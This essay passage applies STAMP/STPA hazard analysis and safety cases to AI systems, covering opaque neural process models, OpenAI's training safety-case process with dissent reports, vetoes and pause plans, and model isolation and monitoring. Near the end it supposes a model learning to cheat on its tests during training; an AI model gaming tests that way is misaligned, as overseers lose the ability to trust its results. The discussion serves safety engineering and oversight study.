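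A learned model often has no full specification. The engineers of the Mars Polar Lander could compare its software with written requirements and see which one was missing. For a learned model, training examples replace many of these requirements but cover only some situations. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) points out that an AI may operate exactly as trained and still lead to a hazard.

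An STPA team can decide that an insulin pump controlled by a machine-learning model must not deliver insulin when the patient's blood sugar is already too low. Engineers can enforce this rule with a separate device, whatever the model has learned. The team will find it harder to explain why the model might order such a dose, and therefore to predict when it will.

STPA usually explains an unsafe control action by a wrong process model. In an aircraft's brake unit, an engineer can find the variable that records a landing. A neural network that chooses insulin doses may have no variable for "the patient has just eaten", only a large set of numbers that together determine the dose. An analyst can write a scenario in which the network wrongly registers a meal, but may not be able to tell whether it represents meals at all. The scenario is then a guess about how the network works, and the NRC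 would class the uncertainty as model uncertainty.

AI systems can also change faster than an analyst can study them. Rismani's insulin case took eight months of monthly meetings, and a company can update a model several times in that period. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* proposes requiring that safeguards always match what the deployed model can do. If the model's abilities exceed the safeguards, the system must detect this and either strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model. This resembles Leveson's advice to monitor the assumptions behind a design. The requirement works only if someone can measure the model's abilities. If a test misses one, the safeguards will appear adequate even when they are not.

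Speed also matters during operation. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* singles out control actions with the wrong timing or duration as especially hard to deal with, because an AI can act much faster than the person supervising it, so a correct command to stop may come too late.

Analysts who use language models to help with an STPA bring the same problem into the analysis. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026), by researchers at Iowa State University, reports an STPA of such tools. The hazards include a request to the model that the tool never logs, and two parts of one analysis that come from different versions of the model. If the two parts disagreed, an engineer might not know whether the plant or the model was the reason. The researchers say that classical STPA never raises these hazards, but they found them by applying its usual four kinds of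 unsafe control action to a new system.

### Safety cases at AI companies

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that governments encourage developers to produce and share safety cases, and consider using them to check compliance with future regulation. But a safety case covers only a given context, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). People use one general-purpose model to write poems, check contracts and ask about medicines, so its developer can't describe every context in advance.

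OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has started with a narrower proposal in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026. The paper covers training by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, and the company wants structured safety documents before any such run continues. It calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and accepts that they are hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because complexity emerges at each new level of capability.

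Bu Shuqing's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on a Chinese financial news site, describes OpenAI's safety guidelines for AI training. Someone from another team looks for weaknesses in the safety case and writes a "dissent report" with an independent view of the risk, and the training team must reply. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and each of them can veto the training run. If a new problem, such as a security flaw, could undermine the case, the company must start a plan to pause all affected training.

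The dissent report addresses Leveson's complaint that people who write a safety case look for evidence in its favour. How well it works will depend on who writes it. Kroll and colleagues cite experiments in which a team member who played devil's advocate had limited effect when the others knew the dissent wasn't genuine. They say a critic needs independence, information, protection from retaliation and influence over the decision. The veto supplies some influence, but it belongs to senior leaders of a company that wants to finish the run. The pause plan is a stronger feature because it allows new information to overturn the safety case.

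In November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described protections for later stages as well. The company isolates models during research, tests and closely monitors them when its own staff use them, and adds protections against misuse when it releases them. But if the developers underestimate what a model can do, they may make the isolation, tests and monitoring too weak at the same time.

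OpenAI has also learned from problems after release. The Express Tribune's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says 'time for trial and error is over'* (2026) reports that a former employee described this policy, "iterative deployment", as releasing systems and strengthening the safeguards when problems emerge. The policy produces the failure records that AI lacks, but only by letting the failures happen, which may be acceptable for a rude answer but unacceptable for an irreversible loss.

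Developers have an advantage over most accident investigators because they can repeat parts of the event. According to Bu, OpenAI's guidelines call for ablation or resampling experiments to find the root causes of serious misbehaviour. In an ablation, researchers remove one suspected factor and see what changes. In resampling, they repeat a process that involves chance to see how often the same result appears.

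Suppose a model learns to cheat on its tests in 12 of 20 small training runs with a certain set of exercises, and in 3 of 20 without them. Ladkin's counterfactual test would not count the exercises as a cause, because the cheating could have happened anyway. But the experiment shows that they probably make cheating much more likely. Nobody could establish from a single voyage that the crew's hurry made the capsize of the *Herald of Free Enterprise* much more likely.

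Such experiments have limits. Repeating the largest training runs many times would cost too much, and a small model may not behave like a large one. Researchers also can't rerun the company's history to find out whether someone would have checked the exercises if the launch date had been later.
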